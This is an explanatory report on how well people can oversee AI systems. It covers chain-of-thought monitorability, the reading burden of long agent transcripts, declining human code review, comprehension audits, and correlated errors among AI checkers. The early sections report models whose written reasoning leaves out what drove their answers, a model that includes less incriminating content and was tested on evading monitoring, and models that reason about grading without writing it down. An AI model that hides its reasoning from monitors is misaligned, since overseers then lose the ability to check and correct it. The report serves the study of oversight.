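The researchers tested whether the model reasoned about everything else in writing and took sex into account only at the end. They added the patient's sex at the point where the model had settled on an answer, leaving the earlier text unchanged. This had only about 7 per cent of the full effect, so the patient's sex must mostly have affected the diagnosis through the reasoning itself, perhaps by slightly changing many steps that were about something else.

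Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide when a model has to spend many tokens in a row on what people are looking for. The complex hints probably required this. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) similarly argues mathematically that reasoning necessary for a task must carry information about the output, but not necessarily the information a monitor wants. The thyroid experiment used a small model and harmless facts, so it doesn't show how often larger models leave dangerous intentions out of their reasoning.

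### What laboratories report now

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, a longer report on the model, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

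OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also concludes that people need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. According to *Value Leakage*, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 describe models that reason about how training will grade them, mostly without writing this down.

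*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra is looped, so some of its reasoning never becomes text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka argues that looping adds hidden computation much as making a model larger does. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains critics' worry that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later.

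Tests without written reasoning suggest that Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. Researchers measure this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* reported 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on a broader set of tasks. In *Think Fast* (2026), the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

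*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which each sum depends on earlier ones. Without written reasoning, Astra managed about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. This is surprising if Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, but it doesn't prove Pachocki wrong, because a better-trained model may use the same depth more efficiently.

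### How long it would take to read

An AI agent, a model that works on a long task by itself, might produce a transcript of five million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 3.75 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take a person 250 hours, or about 31 working days. Redoing the arithmetic a trillion-parameter model did to produce them would take about 280 billion careers.

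A person could read all 7,500 pages, but checking them would take longer. At 20 pages a day, the pace assumed earlier for proofs, it would take a year and a half. A company that ran a thousand such agents every day would need about 31,000 people just to keep up at the faster pace of reading without checking.

Several people could split up a transcript, but someone who starts at page 3,000 may miss what an earlier page explains, as Carla did with Mill Lane. A person could also look up only the passages about one decision. This works if the reasons are in those passages, but in the thyroid experiment, even reasoning that mentioned the patient's sex almost never showed that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues had a language model label millions of chains of thought and checked only a few dozen by hand.

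### Testing whether an answer needed its reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on its written reasoning by changing the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) surveys this method among others. For example, if a model multiplies 347 by 286, writes out the three partial products and answers 99,242, researchers can change a digit in one of the products and check whether the model still answers 99,242.

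1. *Remove the reasoning.* Researchers make the model answer at once, many times. If it is still usually right, it didn't need the text.
2. *Change a step.* They replace 2,082 with 2,092 in the first row and let the model continue. An answer of 99,252 would show that it used that row. If it still answers 99,242 without writing a correction, it has another way of getting there.
3. *Reword a step.* They write "two thousand and eighty-two" instead. If the answer stays the same, the model probably used the meaning of the line and not some accident of its wording.

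If a model fails without its written reasoning, changes its answer to match an altered number in that reasoning, and keeps its answer when the reasoning is reworded, that is good evidence that it needed readable reasoning for this answer. For a diagnosis, researchers would also have to test each influence they care about, such as the patient's sex. They could compare how much sex affects the diagnosis when the model reasons about it in writing and when the written reasoning leaves it out. If the effect is just as large when it is left out, the model doesn't need readable reasoning to take sex into account, even if it needs the rest of the text to reach a diagnosis.

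## Whether people check as much as they could

A person could read an AI agent's five-million-token transcript in about 31 working days, but someone has to decide to do it. Software development is a good place to see how much people check when they can. A developer submits changes as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before merging it into the program. Most pull requests are short enough to read in one sitting, but AI tools have greatly increased their number.

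### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. (These averages exclude people active for fewer than three months.) By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

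The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

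People didn't do less reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. At the rates in the table, the number that people reviewed with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers didn't seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Developers only undo a change when somebody notices a problem, and they may notice fewer problems if they review less.

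Hiring more reviewers would help for a while. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the work of reviewing grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them another 2.6 years before they fall behind. At this company's rate of growth, it would give them well under a year. Spending less time on each item can make reviews worse. Naito reports that when patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

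### What comment counts show

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared code review in 2,135 open-source AI projects from 224 organisations across two periods, January to March 2024 and October 2025 to June 2026. They counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of code, per 1,000 lines changed, in merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. The table's figures for lines and comments per pull request are calculated from their reported totals.

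| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, even where the researchers detected no AI. Much of this drop happened because pull requests got longer. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and they fell equally with and without detected AI. The detection methods miss AI tools that leave no trace, so the middle column probably includes some AI-written code.

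The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but 20 per cent in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44 per cent, so part of the fall came from changes in the mix of projects sampled.

A low comment rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to read, and good code needs fewer review comments. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely or not at all. Reviewers may also have discussed the change elsewhere.

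Counts of reviews can also overstate how much people check. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, 71 per cent of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, against 65 per cent of the human-written ones, but AI systems did much of that reviewing. According to the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. A quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix an error.

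*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones, and suggests that reviewers engage more actively with the agents' pull requests. This conclusion follows only if people wrote the extra comments, but in the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, AI systems wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on agents' work.

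### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors, much as a student defends a thesis.

The auditors, ideally from outside the company, choose the work. They pick some of it at random and some because it is important or shows warning signs, such as fewer comments as output rises. They study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team can use software to find and display its work, but must answer questions without help from AI. Nobody has to know everything, as long as at least one person can explain each important part. The audit requires three depths of understanding:

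- *Deep understanding* of the design, of how the code behaves and fails, and of why the team made its decisions.
- *Familiarity* with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- *Limited understanding* of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour. The team doesn't have to explain these any better than the rest of the field can.

In one invented example, a program tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores any test that stops early. A colleague then reads the code and finds that the program replaces missing scores with the median of the other versions' scores, so a version that never finished its test could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails even though people had reviewed every pull request.

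After a failure, the team must stop developing the work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, until the team has shown that it understands. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

A few random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's.

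A team can pass the audit even if it is wrong. In another invented example, an engineer has a poor reason for dismissing an odd result, but she passes because she can explain what she did and sees the weakness when the auditor asks. A team could also pass without being able to say why its model gives any particular answer. The audit therefore tests whether people understand how they built and trained a model, but not the computation the model carries out.

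### Letting AI systems do the checking

AI reviewers can read every pull request, and they don't get tired. By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI reviewers covered more of the company's work than people did, with no visible rise in the share of changes that were reverted. Even an imperfect checker is useful if it catches faults that others miss.

How useful it is depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker adds nothing, and 10 per cent still get through. Between these extremes, if r is the correlation between their misses,

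share that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09r

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. They calculate that the ten judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, the two checkers would both miss about 2.9 per cent of faults, nearly three times as many as independent checkers would both miss but far fewer than one checker would miss alone. The correlation may be higher when the same model writes and reviews the code, as it may be when a person rechecks her own work.

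Choosing a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a specialised grading model. Shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreements among the human graders could explain this. A proof assistant avoids the problem by applying fixed rules, but it can check only formal arguments.

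In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because shared blind spots spread. Naito adds that somebody has to check the AI checker. People can do this without repeating all its work, for example by planting 1,000 known faults and counting how many of them two checkers both miss. If each checker misses about 100, the overlap should be about 10 when their misses are independent and about 100 when they coincide. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for shared mistakes. Planting faults tests only for the kinds of fault that people think to plant.

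### Rare faults and fading skills

Human review has fallen more from a lack of attention than from a lack of ability. Most of the developers could presumably still understand a pull request if they studied it, but they had less time for each one. Some have also lost the habit. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

People also pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler task if people could correct their last answer,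 so some of the misses may have been hasty key presses. But in later experiments with luggage images, people still missed many rare targets.

If code review works the same way, more reliable AI would make reviewers worse at finding the faults that remain, but fewer faults would get through overall. Reviewers would miss 3.5 faults per 100 pull requests if half of all pull requests had faults, and 0.3 if one in 100 did. The total missed would rise only if the number of pull requests grew more than about twelvefold. Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and planted faults might do the same for code reviewers. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people checked automated advice more when they felt accountable for their decisions.

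Other studies concern people's ability to check. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. AI use left them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs. The study covered one short session with people new to the library, so it shows that those who used AI learned less, but it doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

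Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had become less skilled or, being used to AI prompts, were looking less carefully without them.

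How much a loss of skill matters depends on what the check requires. Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that some checks take little skill, while others take nearly as much as doing the work. For example, anyone can confirm that 7 solves an equation by substituting it, but judging whether the equation describes the problem is almost as hard as writing it. Calculators didn't cause the collapse in mathematical skill that people feared. Osano thinks this is because students learned the basics first and calculators did only a narrow part of the work, whereas AI can attempt all of it.

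Catalini and colleagues worry that there will be too few experts in the future, because people usually become good checkers by doing the routine work that companies now give to AI. They base this on an economic argument, not on measurements. If they are right, giving reviewers more time won't be enough, because companies will also have to train people on work that AI could do faster.
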